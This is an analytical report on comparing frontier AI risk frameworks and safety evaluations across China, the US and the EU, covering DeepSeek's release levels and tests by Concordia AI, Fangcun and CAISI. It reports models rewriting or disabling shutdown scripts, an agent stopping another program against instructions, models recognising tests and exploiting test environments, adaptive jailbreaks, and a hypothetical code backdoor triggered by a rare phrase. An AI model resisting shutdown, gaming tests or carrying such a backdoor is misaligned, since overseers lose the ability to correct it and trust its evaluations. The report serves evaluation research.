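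The new version also analyses cases in which models deceived their evaluators and refused shutdown commands. It adds five risk levels, with detailed rules for each industry, and regulatory sandboxes, where companies can try out systems under set conditions for entry and exemption from liability. A Bulgarian news report, *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*, calls version 3.0 the first official Chinese warning that the most powerful models can bypass their protections and resist shutdown. That probably overstates the change, since the framework has covered loss of control from its first version, though its use of real cases seems to be new.

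Many of the other entries in 3.0 have no counterpart in American frameworks. In OhmyNews' account, they include illegal information that threatens ideological security, "cognitive warfare", damage to cultural diversity, and personalised feeds that create what Chinese writers call an "information cocoon". One clause treats supply-chain cuts caused by some countries' export controls as an inherent safety risk of AI. An American agency could hardly accept that clause in a shared list, because accepting it would mean conceding that its own government's chip policy is a safety hazard. Another appendix includes respect for national sovereignty, and the right not to be forced to take sides, among the standards for trustworthy AI.

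### A crosswalk of the severe risks

A shared list does not need those entries. The comparison below covers only the four risks that the EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to examine, and shows where other frameworks deal with them. The second Chinese framework listed comes from Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI. The dates matter because developers often revise these documents.

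| Framework | Cyberattacks | Chemical, biological and similar weapons | Manipulation | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice (July 2025) | Yes | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Yes | Yes |
| TC260 framework (2024 to 2026) | Yes | Nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons | Under cognitive warfare and related entries | Yes |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI (categories of version 1.0, July 2025) | Yes | Biological and chemical | Yes | Yes |
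| DeepSeek policy (December 2026) | Yes | Chemical and biological | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Yes | Biological and chemical; nuclear and radiological under study | No longer a tracked category | Partly, through AI self-improvement |
| Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy (February 2026) | No formal threshold | Chemical and biological | No formal threshold | Partly, through sabotage and automated research |
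| Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) | Yes | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Yes | Partly, through automated research and models that could undermine human control |

The mismatches do not follow national borders. DeepSeek is closer to the EU and Google DeepMind on manipulation than OpenAI and Anthropic are, while TC260 and the EU both go further than DeepSeek on nuclear weapons. A Chinese developer that adopted all four categories would have little trouble filling in the risk headings of a European model report, except for the radiological and nuclear part.

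Loss of control is the hardest column to fill because the American companies mostly track abilities that might lead to it. OpenAI asks whether a model could greatly speed up AI research, and Anthropic also asks whether a model has opportunities for high-stakes sabotage. A model's research ability doesn't establish whether it would obey people or resist shutdown. The "yes" in the EU's row and the "partly" in OpenAI's can therefore be based on quite different tests.

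The framework from Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI uses yellow lines as early warnings and red lines to mark unacceptable risks. A developer can release a model that falls below the yellow line and keep monitoring it. Between the two lines, the developer has to strengthen safeguards and control access, and beyond the red line it has to suspend development or deployment. Assessors classify a model by considering where people would use it, who might misuse it, and which of its capabilities would help them do so. The same model might therefore stay below a line in a supervised hospital system but cross it as a free download.

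This framework has already influenced DeepSeek, whose policy refers to the red-line categories of version 2.0, according to the ChinaTechNews article *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). Concordia AI also tested a DeepSeek model that autumn. Its *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) says that DeepSeek commissioned the work but could not revise or veto the findings.

*Promising Topics for US-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compares a much wider set of documents, covering more than 40 policy and corporate governance texts from the United States and China in their original languages. It records which risks and governance approaches the texts contain, using categories adapted from AGORA, an archive of AI governance documents. It finds strong or moderate overlap between the two countries on several topics, including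 concern about opaque algorithms and unreliable systems, the value of involving many kinds of stakeholder, and the use of AI to improve safety.

These topics are mostly broader than the four in the crosswalk, so the study gives better support for starting a conversation than for sharing a threshold. Comparing texts also has limits. If a Chinese ministry and an American company both write that AI should be reliable, a coder will record an overlap, even if they would disagree about which systems to reject. A text also doesn't show whether anyone follows it. Reading the originals helps with a word like anquan, but the researcher still has to decide which English category it belongs in. The study appeared in May 2025, before the EU's Code, TC260's two later versions and DeepSeek's policy.

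### DeepSeek's policy of December 2026

On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek posted a 12-page summary of its AI systemic risk management policy in the transparency centre of its website. The underlying framework is an internal document that covers a model's whole life cycle. The policy sets the conditions for publishing the weights of future models and does not close any existing ones. In the policy, DeepSeek says it remains committed to open weights.

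DeepSeek assesses each model in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. In each area, assessors ask, in order, what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level. The Yicai article *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) illustrates why the second question matters by distinguishing a model that can deceive people from one that is also inclined to.

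The answer to the third question depends on how people access a model, so DeepSeek decides separately whether to host it and whether to release its weights. Approval to offer a model through the website or API does not authorise the company to publish the weights (Exame, 2026).

Before it publishes any weights, DeepSeek must test the model in all four areas with its service-level guardrails switched off. This makes the tested model closer to the one people can download, though a cautious assessor would also test a copy retrained to remove refusals.

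DeepSeek assigns a model a level in each risk area based on how the model compares with the strongest open-weight model at the time and the leading hosted models. Overall rankings don't count, so a model that is mediocre at most things could still reach L3 for cyberattacks.

| Level | Capability in the risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Pass the applicable safety assessments |
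| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | Red-line analysis, strict safeguards, tests without guardrails, consideration of a phased release, and the ethics committee's approval |
| L3 | At or above the frontier | No release unless a red-line analysis confirms a margin of safety; the committee must also approve |

The committee in the table is DeepSeek's AI Science and Technology Ethics Committee, which oversees the policy. According to 刘, it has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs, drawn from management and from the security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. It can invite outside experts as needed. DeepSeek also requires the teams that evaluate models to be independent of those that release them. This protects the test results from commercial pressure, but it protects the committee's decision much less, because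 the committee includes people from management and product. 刘 doubts whether companies will keep such safety promises when they conflict with business interests.

The margin of safety is the distance between the risk remaining after safeguards and DeepSeek's red line. According to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026), the L3 rule says DeepSeek may not publish weights unless its analysis confirms a margin that it has recorded internally. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can suspend the release, substitute another version of the model or remove the dangerous capability.

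DeepSeek decides how wide the margin has to be. Its policy contains no numerical limits, and the company explains there that its red lines rest mainly on expert judgement and on an international discussion that is still taking shape. DeepSeek does not commit to publishing the full analysis for its most capable models. Each future model card will include a statement of the risks that DeepSeek evaluated and its reasons for the release. Outsiders could learn from this statement that the committee found a margin, but they could not check whether other experts would have found one.

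DeepSeek will review the policy at least once a year, according to Bnews' *DeepSeek công bố chính sách quản lý rủi ro AI*. As of early December 2026, the company had only just published it, so there was no record yet of the committee delaying or refusing a release.

### Levels that move and thresholds that stay put

DeepSeek's levels can be written as three conditions. For a given risk area, let *c* be the new model's capability, *o* that of the strongest open-weight model at the time, and *f* that of the leading hosted model.

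- L1 if *c* < *o*
- L2 if *o* ≤ *c* < *f*
- L3 if *c* ≥ *f*

*o* and *f* rise as other companies release better models, while *c* stays the same unless someone changes the model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind instead define a threshold by describing a capability. If *h* is the level of skill in that description, the model crosses the threshold when *c* ≥ *h*, regardless of what anyone else has released.

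Suppose a test has 100 hacking tasks. In January, a Chinese developer that follows DeepSeek's rules finishes a model that solves 60 of them, and doesn't change the model after that. An American developer has a fixed threshold and counts any model that solves more than 50 tasks as high-risk.

| Month | Strongest open-weight model | Leading hosted model | The unchanged model | Level under DeepSeek's rules | Rating under the fixed threshold |
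|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 45 | 58 | 60 | L3 | High-risk |
| June | 52 | 75 | 60 | L2 | High-risk |
| December | 63 | 88 | 60 | L1 | High-risk |

In January the model beats everything available, so the developer can't publish the weights unless it finds a margin of safety. By June the leading hosted model has reached 75, so the same weights are now L2 and the committee can approve their release if the other conditions are met. In December another company publishes weights that score 63, so the model drops to L1. An attacker could do as much with it in December as in January, and the American developer would rate it high-risk throughout.

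If open-weight models stay four to nine months behind the best closed ones, a model that only just reaches the frontier in some risk area would fall to L1 within about that time.

There is a reasonable case for letting the level fall, because the relevant harm from publishing a model's weights is the harm it adds. If attackers can already download a model that solves 63 tasks, withholding one that solves 60 will stop few of them and will deprive researchers and defenders of a useful tool. DeepSeek makes the related argument that open weights let security teams run models locally and help others build safety tools.

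This defence has two weaknesses. First, an extra model can add harm even if it isn't the strongest, because it may run on cheaper hardware or be easier to retrain. Second, the rules can let the whole field move toward riskier releases. Suppose five developers each judge their models only against the others'. If one of them is less careful or unlucky and publishes a much stronger model, the other four can release anything below it as L1, without anyone having asked whether attackers should have that capability.

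DeepSeek's red lines are meant to prevent this, since they do not depend on rivals. But the policy requires a red-line analysis only at L2 and L3, while a model at L1 goes through ordinary safety assessments. The part of the policy that could work like a fixed threshold therefore no longer applies once the field has moved past that threshold. DeepSeek could close much of this gap by requiring the analysis at every level.

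Relative levels do have a practical advantage. If one team runs all three models with the same tools, budget and prompts, many errors in its set-up will affect them similarly, so the ranking may hold even where the scores are poor estimates of real skill. This works less well for *f*, because outsiders can usually test a leading American model only through its public interface, where filters may block the hacking tasks. DeepSeek would test its own candidate with the filters off. If the American model's filters did block tasks, the candidate would look closer to the frontier than it is and be pushed towards L3, which is an error on the cautious side.

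Fixed thresholds are also hard to match with each other. Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, a model reaches the "High" level for biological and chemical weapons if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Because the baseline stays in 2021, the release of newer rival models can't lower a model's rating. Anthropic's threshold also concerns people with basic technical training, but a model meets it if it could significantly help them make or obtain such weapons and use them, with potentially catastrophic results. A model that helps with the chemistry but not with dispersal might therefore meet OpenAI's threshold and not Anthropic's. Two teams could also disagree about what "meaningful" and "significantly" require.

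American companies also take rivals into account, though at a different stage. OpenAI's framework allows it to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable protection, provided that it says so publicly and judges that this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. OpenAI's model would still be rated "High". Under DeepSeek's rules the rating itself changes, so a foreign reader who sees "L1" can't tell from the rating that the model was once L3.

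The EU's Code lets signatories choose their own thresholds, within limits. They must define measurable risk tiers in terms of a model's capabilities, include at least one tier the model has not reached, and leave a safety margin when deciding whether a risk is acceptable. DeepSeek has something similar to the safety margin, but its levels would be harder to fit to the Code because a model at L3, the highest level, has none left to reach. DeepSeek could perhaps offer its red lines as the missing tier if it described them precisely enough to measure.

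A foreign authority could still convert some of DeepSeek's levels if it knew the date and the two reference models, and could test those models itself. In the example, a rating of L2 in June means a score from 52 up to 75 tasks, which is entirely above the American threshold of 50, so the authority could treat the model as high-risk without testing it. The same rating in January would mean a score from 45 up to 58, which falls on both sides of the threshold, so the authority would need the actual result. L1 gives only an upper limit and L3 only a lower one. DeepSeek could make this conversion possible by naming the reference models, the date and the level in each risk area in the statement it has promised to add to its model cards.

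## What makes a safety test comparable across countries

Two institutes can compare safety results if they tested the same model with the same protections, tools, effort, language and scoring, and ran enough tests to rule out chance. They also need to know whether the model recognised it was being tested. Published results seldom meet all of these conditions, even when the numbers look similar.

In autumn 2026 two Beijing organisations tested whether DeepSeek models would resist being shut down. Concordia AI reported a rate of 40%. Fangcun AI, a safety company whose core members come from Tsinghua University, reported 39%, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*. The teams used different tests on different models, so the match may well be a coincidence rather than independent confirmation.

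### Concordia AI's assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro

DeepSeek paid for Concordia AI's assessment of V4 Pro 0813, the August version of its flagship model, but had no say over the findings. Concordia designed the tests, ran them and interpreted the results. It agreed on its fee in advance, so the fee did not depend on the results.

These terms do not cover the choice of evaluator. DeepSeek picked Concordia, and a company that dislikes one report can hire someone else for the next. Metro Libre's *DeepSeek encarga a una consultora externa una evaluación* reports that Concordia had also worked with Z.ai in September on the risks of its open-weight models. A Z.ai model is among the comparisons. A foreign authority would want to know this before relying on the results, though it doesn't make them wrong.

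The assessment covers cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Concordia compared the model with its April predecessor, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It had black-box access, meaning it sent requests through a programming interface and studied the responses without looking inside the model.

V4 Pro's dangerous capabilities were below those of the best open-weight and proprietary models in all five areas. Under the release policy that DeepSeek published a week later, V4 Pro would probably be at L1, the level with the lightest conditions. Concordia warns that a less capable model is not necessarily safer to deploy, because people may find it easier to get past its safeguards.

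The detailed findings are mixed. The model could help someone find and exploit software flaws, but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. It beat human baselines on some biology benchmarks and might make laboratory troubleshooting easier for people with little training. Its attempts at covert manipulation were easier to spot than its predecessor's. It avoided harmful persuasion more often than its predecessor, but less often than the other models.

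On loss of control, Concordia found that the model had little ability to self-replicate, self-improve or act covertly for long. But in the relevant tests, it rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being turned off 40% of the time without guardrails and 12% of the time with them.

Concordia also ran adaptive jailbreak attacks, in which the attacker keeps adjusting the prompts to get past a model's refusals. Safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the risk area. Guardrails improved resistance by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology. One range can't be subtracted from the other, because the area with the largest loss may not be the one with the largest gain.

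CAISI examined the April version of V4 Pro. CAISI, Concordia and Fangcun all evaluated DeepSeek models from 2026, but no two used the same set-up.

| | CAISI | Concordia AI | Fangcun AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | V4 Pro, April version | V4 Pro 0813 | V4.1 Flash-1017 |
| Who paid | US government | DeepSeek | Not DeepSeek |
| Access | Weights on CAISI's own servers | Programming interface, black-box | DeepSeek's public interface |
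| Guardrails | None added | Tested with and without | As on the public interface |
| Main question | How capable is it? | How dangerous is it, and do its safeguards hold? | Does it stay within limits as an agent? |

### The same model with the same protections

Testers first have to identify the exact version of the model. Concordia found that V4 Pro's safety improved substantially between April and August, so CAISI's results from the spring don't describe the model that DeepSeek's users had by the autumn. Fangcun's test dates leave the version unclear. It tested through the public interface from 4 to 25 October, but V4.1 Flash-1017 only came out on 17 October. The earliest runs may have covered older models for comparison, but a foreign reader would need a version number for each run to be sure.

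The developer of a hosted model can change it at any time. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that organisations building on someone else's model therefore cannot freeze the configuration they tested. The developer cannot change weights that have already been downloaded, and two institutes can confirm that they hold identical copies by each computing a checksum, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file.

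Institutes in different countries could still run their copies of the same model differently. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 in a compressed format that stores each number in 8 bits instead of 16, because Z.ai seemed to serve that version to its own users. CAISI then reproduced Z.ai's published results on two benchmarks to check that neither the compression nor a configuration error had lowered the scores. Institutes could likewise check that they can reproduce known results on a shared reference model before they compare new ones.

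Whether guardrails are on can affect a test result more than which version of the model is tested. Concordia's two shutdown figures for one model are 28 points apart, so two institutes could easily conclude that they had tested different models if only one of them left the guardrails on. CAISI used both settings in its GLM-5.2 report. It disabled the American models' system-level safeguards to measure capability and turned them back on to measure protection. In the protection tests, it ran the Chinese models without added filters, as someone running a downloaded copy would.

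Both choices suit CAISI's questions, but a Chinese institute would struggle to repeat the capability comparison. With access only to the public versions of the American models, it might measure a smaller gap because of their filters, even though both institutes reported their results honestly.

### Tools, prompts and effort

Laboratories also use different test harnesses. DeepSeek measured V4 Pro 0813's coding scores with DeepSeek Harness, at the model's maximum reasoning effort, according to the model card in FriendliAI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813*. CAISI uses an agent from Inspect, a testing toolkit that the British institute developed. CAISI acknowledges that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, tend to be lower than other evaluators', and says the likely reason is differences in prompts, tools and budgets.

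Laboratories that set the same token budget also need to count tokens the same way. CAISI counts weighted tokens, which are the output tokens plus 23% of the unique input tokens and 2% of the total input. Suppose an agent writes 200,000 tokens, reads 400,000 new ones, and rereads its own history until the total input reaches 10 million. It has used 200,000 + 92,000 + 200,000 = 492,000 weighted tokens, just under CAISI's limit of 500,000 for a SWE-Bench problem. A laboratory that applied the same limit but counted every token equally would have stopped the agent much earlier.

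One instruction in the prompt can change a result more than all of this. In Fangcun's tests, V4.1 Flash disabled the shutdown software in 39% of cases after a warning that shutdown was imminent. When the testers explicitly told it to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 2%. If one institute included that instruction and another left it out, they would report very different levels of danger from the same model, so they need to exchange their full prompts as well as their scores.

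Testers also differ in how hard they try to draw out a capability. They can write better prompts, supply better tools, allow more attempts, or retrain the model to stop it refusing. A success is therefore easier to use abroad than a failure. If a British team records a model completing a network attack, an official in Beijing can be confident that the model can do this under those conditions. If the team records no success, the model might still complete the attack with a larger budget. Concordia's finding that V4 Pro cannot complete an attack on a live target is a negative result, so its value depends on how hard the testers tried.

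### Languages, graders and the international network

Much of the practical experience with running one test in several countries comes from a network of government institutes. It started in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and later became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its founding members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States, but not China. A former State Department official, writing in Just Security in August 2026, still described the network as the United States and nine other governments sharing evaluation methods.

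The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran a pilot test of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in November 2024. They tested its academic knowledge, its skill in several languages, and its tendency to invent facts that were not in a text they supplied.

Singapore's institute led a larger multilingual exercise in February 2025. The teams gave two open-weight models more than 6,000 newly translated prompts in ten languages, including English, Mandarin, Cantonese, Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. Both human annotators and a grader model (an AI model that scores another model's answers) assessed the responses.

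Both the safeguards and the grader model held up better in some languages than in others. The teams concluded that they needed translations adapted to each culture, tougher checks on the grader's instructions and clearer guidelines for the human annotators. A literal translation can make a model look safer than it is. If a prompt about a British bank fraud makes little sense in Kiswahili, the model may give a confused, harmless answer, which a grader may count as a refusal.

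A third exercise, in July 2025, tested agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led on cybersecurity. The teams ran public benchmarks on both open and closed models, but they studied problems of method more than the scores, so the results are not a ranking of models.

Agents are harder to grade because they can cause harm while reaching a correct answer. In one of Fangcun's long tasks, the DeepSeek model stopped another agent's program to free up memory, despite instructions not to interfere. A grader that checked only whether the model finished the task would have missed this. Two institutes therefore have to agree whether to score the final output or the whole sequence of actions.

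Testers also have to agree on what the score means. CAISI measured separately whether GLM-5.2 complied with harmful requests and how much relevant detail it gave. Jailbreaks often reduced the amount of detail, so a team that measured only compliance might record a successful attack when a team that measured detail would see a less useful answer. CAISI did not check whether the biology answers were accurate.

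The network's published accounts of the language and agent exercises list no mainland Chinese institute as a participant, although Mandarin was one of the test languages. Before the APEC summit in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the US and China would share methods for evaluating advanced models, according to dnoticias.pt's *Modelo de inteligência artificial da DeepSeek resistiu a tentativas de desativação* (2026). Neither government mentioned this plan in its statement after the summit.

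### How many runs are enough

Even an identical test gives slightly different results each time, because models choose their words partly at random. If a model does something in a share *p* of *n* independent runs, the standard error of that share is

sqrt(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

The standard error is roughly how far the share would typically move if the same team repeated the whole experiment. When comparing two teams, the combined error is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. If their results differ by more than 1.96 times this combined error, chance alone would produce such a difference less than 5% of the time.

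CAISI reports that GLM-5.2 solved 39.3% of 285 hacking challenges. The formula gives a standard error of sqrt(0.393 × 0.607/285), or 2.9 percentage points, which matches CAISI's figure. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 solved 48.4%, with a standard error of 3.0 points. The difference is 9.1 points, or 2.2 times the combined standard error of about 4.2 points. Opus is probably better at these challenges, but the difference is too small to be certain.

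Suppose two institutes test the same model for shutdown resistance, and one finds a rate of 40% and the other 30%.

| Runs at each institute | Standard error at 40% | Standard error at 30% | Difference needed to exceed chance | Is 10 points enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 11.0 points | 10.2 points | 29 points | No |
| 100 | 4.9 points | 4.6 points | 13 points | No |
| 200 | 3.5 points | 3.2 points | 9 points | Yes, just |
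| 500 | 2.2 points | 2.0 points | 6 points | Yes |

The institutes would have no reason to think their results disagreed after 20 runs each, but after 500 each they should look for a difference in their set-ups. The same arithmetic applies to Concordia's figures of 40% and 12%. If each figure came from 50 relevant tests, there would be 20 rewrites in one group and 6 in the other. The difference would be 3.4 times the combined error, so chance would be an unlikely explanation.

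The formula is unreliable for very small samples, which are common in expensive tests. In the simulated company network that UK AISI and CAISI used, Kimi K3 completed the attack in 1 of 10 attempts, while the two strongest closed models managed 6 and 7. The gap between 1 and 6 is 2.75 combined errors by the formula, but Fisher's exact test, which is designed for small counts, gives a probability of about 6% that a split at least that uneven would occur by chance. The gap between 1 and 7 is more convincing, at about 2%, and the one between 6 and 7 could easily be chance. These counts exclude partial progress. K3 averaged 17 of the 32 steps, against 28.5 for the leading American models, which is further evidence of a gap.

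The standard error formula doesn't work for a score of zero. K3 never achieved code execution on the 41 browser flaws, so the formula would give a standard error of zero, even though the true rate is still uncertain. A common rule of thumb puts the upper limit of the true rate at about 3/*n*, which here is 7%.

More runs only help if they are independent. Repeating one scenario a hundred times gives a precise figure for that scenario but doesn't show how the model behaves in others, so institutes should report both the number of scenarios and the number of repeats. They should also state whether a score is the average per attempt or the chance of at least one success. A model that succeeds 10% of the time will succeed at least once in ten independent attempts about 65% of the time, which matters if an attacker can keep trying.

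### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a safety test may behave differently in it. Concordia saw frequent signs of this on some benchmarks, including the one for shutdown resistance, and advises caution with those results. Fangcun gives a similar warning. In late November, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai found that several leading Chinese and Western models, including ones from DeepSeek and Meta, could recognise a safety test, as dnoticias.pt also reported.

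This makes the 40% figure harder to interpret, and it could be too high or too low. A model might behave better because it expects an inspection, or it might treat the test as a game and rewrite a script that it would leave alone in a company's real system.

Two good tests can also give different results because the model recognises one more often than the other. Suppose a model rewrites the script in 30% of the runs where it recognises the test and 55% of the runs where it doesn't. If it recognises the test in 60% of runs at one institute, the overall rate is 40%. If a second institute has a more realistic set-up and the model recognises the test in only 20% of runs, the overall rate is 50%. The model is the same at both institutes, and more runs would only confirm the difference.

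To check whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, testers can read logs of its reasoning and compare the runs where it mentions a test with those where it doesn't. Concordia audited its logs this way, and also checked for refusals and unintended shortcuts. It found that V4 Pro sometimes searched for answers directly or exploited weaknesses in the test environment. Reading logs can miss cases, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

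Keeping the questions secret makes a test harder to recognize and to cheat on, but also harder to replicate. Scale AI, an American data company, built a 600-question chemistry benchmark with CAISI and is withholding the questions so that models can't learn the answers, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. A foreign institute can't rerun such a test without access to the questions. Each side could instead run its secret test on a model that the other nominates, and publish a few retired questions so that outsiders can judge the test's quality.

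### CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models

CAISI has produced the main series of government evaluations of Chinese models. FedScoop reported in October 2026 that CAISI had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but the evaluations discussed here all came out under the old name.

In September 2025 CAISI concluded that DeepSeek's models were behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption, and that their censorship could pose risks. In November it judged Kimi K2 Thinking to have been the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release. Evaluations of DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 followed between May and July 2026, and CAISI updated the joint K3 assessment on 12 August.

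The evaluation of DeepSeek's V4 Pro shows how much the choice of tests matters. DeepSeek's own results put the model level with American models about two months old, while CAISI (2026) put the lag at about eight months. V4 Pro scored 90% and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 91% on GPQA-Diamond, a public set of science questions, but they scored 44% and 60% on PortBench, CAISI's private programming test. DeepSeek chose which benchmarks to report, whereas CAISI committed to its list of nine in advance and so could not drop the ones on which DeepSeek did well.

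To combine the benchmarks, CAISI uses a method from educational testing called item response theory. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ. The chance that the model solves the task is

*p* = 1/(1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

CAISI uses a computer to find the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then converts the abilities to a scale on which each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 14, so on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

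Institutes that can't share all their tests could use this method to place their results on one scale, as long as they have some tasks and reference models in common. But the method treats ability as a single quantity, so it poorly describes a model that is strong in biology and weak in hacking. It also can't distinguish a weak model from a weak harness, which is why CAISI kept tools and budgets the same for every model.

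The former State Department official writing in Just Security objects mainly to the pace of US testing of Chinese models, which he calls "slow and sporadic". He says CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but the results stayed inside the Commerce Department for months. The K3 assessment came out much faster, on 23 July, a week after the model.

That assessment was done quickly, so it was narrower. K3's overall cyber score is based on the browser benchmark alone, and its margin of error is wider than the other models'. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reported that K3 scored 32.2%, compared with an average of 76.2% for top American models. Because the testers did not name those models, outsiders cannot repeat the comparison.

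Two of the 2026 reports also give slightly different scores for GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench, the browser test: 21.4% in CAISI's report of 8 July and 24% in the joint assessment two weeks later. If both scores have the standard error of 0.9 points that CAISI gave for the first, they differ by about two combined standard errors, which is at the edge of what chance would produce. A small change in the set-up could also explain the difference. If one agency's score can move this much in two weeks, institutes in different countries shouldn't read much into gaps of two or three points.

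CAISI's reports also mix safety with commercial questions. Its 2025 evaluation ranked DeepSeek on cost and adoption, and its May 2026 evaluation found V4 Pro cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. These findings help American buyers, but they make it easier for a Chinese official to dismiss the safety results as part of a trade dispute.

### What outsiders can learn from open weights

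Foreign institutes don't need a Chinese developer's permission to test its open-weight models. When CAISI ran its own copy of GLM-5.2, Z.ai couldn't watch the tests, refuse access or change the model partway through. Fangcun's chief executive, Li Xiaojian, argues in Global Times that open weights allow more outside scrutiny than closed systems do.

Not having a model's weights can limit which tests evaluators can run. The British and American institutes examined Kimi K3 before Moonshot had published its weights, and the hosting arrangements limited the institutes to a selection of cyber tests. UK AISI planned to run the same tests on it as on other open models once the weights were out.

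Even with complete access to the weights, testers can't answer much of what a regulator might ask. The weights don't include a record of the training data, so testers can't readily establish whether the developer removed dangerous material or trained the model on the test questions. They can't examine versions the company hasn't released, which may be more capable, as Moonshot's unrestricted version of K3.1 Pro was on one cyber benchmark. They also can't measure the filters, monitoring and account bans on the developer's own service. Concordia's figure of 12% for V4 Pro is for a copy with guardrails, and a user of the bare weights might see a figure closer to 40%.

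Some behaviour may also escape testing altogether. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned in November that Chinese models can differ in behaviour and security in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. For example, a model could write sound code in every test and insert a flaw only when a rare phrase appears in the request. No finite set of prompts can rule that out in a Chinese or American model. Records of the model's training and of who had access to it would help investigators decide where to look, but only the developer can supply them.

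## How evidence from one country can count in another

A foreign test report has no automatic effect in another country. Governments and companies can give it some effect through, from weakest to strongest, a crosswalk, a shared international standard, an accredited evaluator or mutual recognition. A crosswalk only helps an official read the report. Accreditation means that an authority has checked an organisation's competence and independence and is willing to rely on its work. Mutual recognition obliges the official to accept the report within agreed limits. By early December 2026, the United States, the EU and China had not agreed to recognise each other's tests of frontier models.

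| Route | What goes in | Who decides | What comes out | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crosswalk | The texts of two frameworks | Whoever compiles the table | A guide to which foreign document answers which local requirement | It binds nobody, and it goes out of date when either text changes |
| International standard | A company's procedures or test methods | National delegations write the standard; an auditor checks the company | A certificate or a report in a known format | Regulators can ignore it, and the main AI standard covers organisations, not models |
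| Accredited evaluator | The evaluator's skills, record and finances | An authority in the country that will use the results | Reports that the authority treats as credible | The developer may still choose, pay and restrict the evaluator |
| Mutual recognition | A product that an approved body has tested to an agreed standard | The governments that signed | A certificate that every member accepts | Members must trust each other's institutions, and they keep exceptions for national security |

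### Crosswalks and machine-readable labels

A crosswalk table could match the risk statement DeepSeek has promised for its model cards to the model report the EU's Code of Practice requires. An official at the AI Office could then find the cyber results quickly, but would still have to decide whether they were good enough. The table would have more authority if the AI Office published it, because companies would expect the office to stand by it. TC260 has issued three versions of its framework in two years, and someone would have to recheck every row of the table after each new one.

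*Position* (Wasi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more technical version. Developers would attach a machine-readable label to each AI system, with a version number and standard entries for bias, energy use and the origin of the training data. Each government would apply its own legal limits to those entries, so officials in Paris and Beijing could reach opposite verdicts from the same record.

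The three proposed subjects leave out cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. A label for those risks would need more detail, because a cyber score means little without the model version, guardrails, tools and token budget. The proposal may be more useful for its account of how such labels spread. Software suppliers already provide a "bill of materials", a machine-readable list of a program's components. According to Wasi and colleagues, an American executive order and later purchasing rules made these lists a practical requirement without a treaty. A hospital or ministry could ask for a safety label before adopting a model, which would give a Chinese developer a commercial reason to supply one.

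*Interoperability in AI Safety Governance* (Chin, Raho and colleagues, 2025), a United Nations University study of Britain, South Korea, China and Singapore, makes a related suggestion. Developers would disclose how they designed and built a system and how people use it, and the institution adopting the system would judge it by the institution's own principles. The study also recommends "ethical self-certification reports". These might work for a classroom tool, but they would be weak evidence about dangerous capabilities, since the developer would be judging itself.

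Its other recommendations include a global benchmark for AI safety and security, one coherent body in each country to deal with foreign counterparts, and joint work on frontier risks. The benchmark comes closest to what testing institutes need. However, the study covered self-driving vehicles, education and cross-border data flows, so it offers little evidence about whether countries could agree on tests of frontier models. The Chinese company SenseTime funded the study, and researchers at a Chinese government-linked institute led the work on China. People close to Chinese policy therefore probably find the recommendations acceptable, though the recommendations don't commit Beijing to anything.

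### What an ISO certificate covers

Two global standards organisations, ISO and the IEC, jointly run the main international committee for AI standards, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42. Its members are national standards bodies, with one vote each. The American body provides the secretariat, and China is a full voting member. SC 42 held its first plenary meeting in Beijing in 2018.

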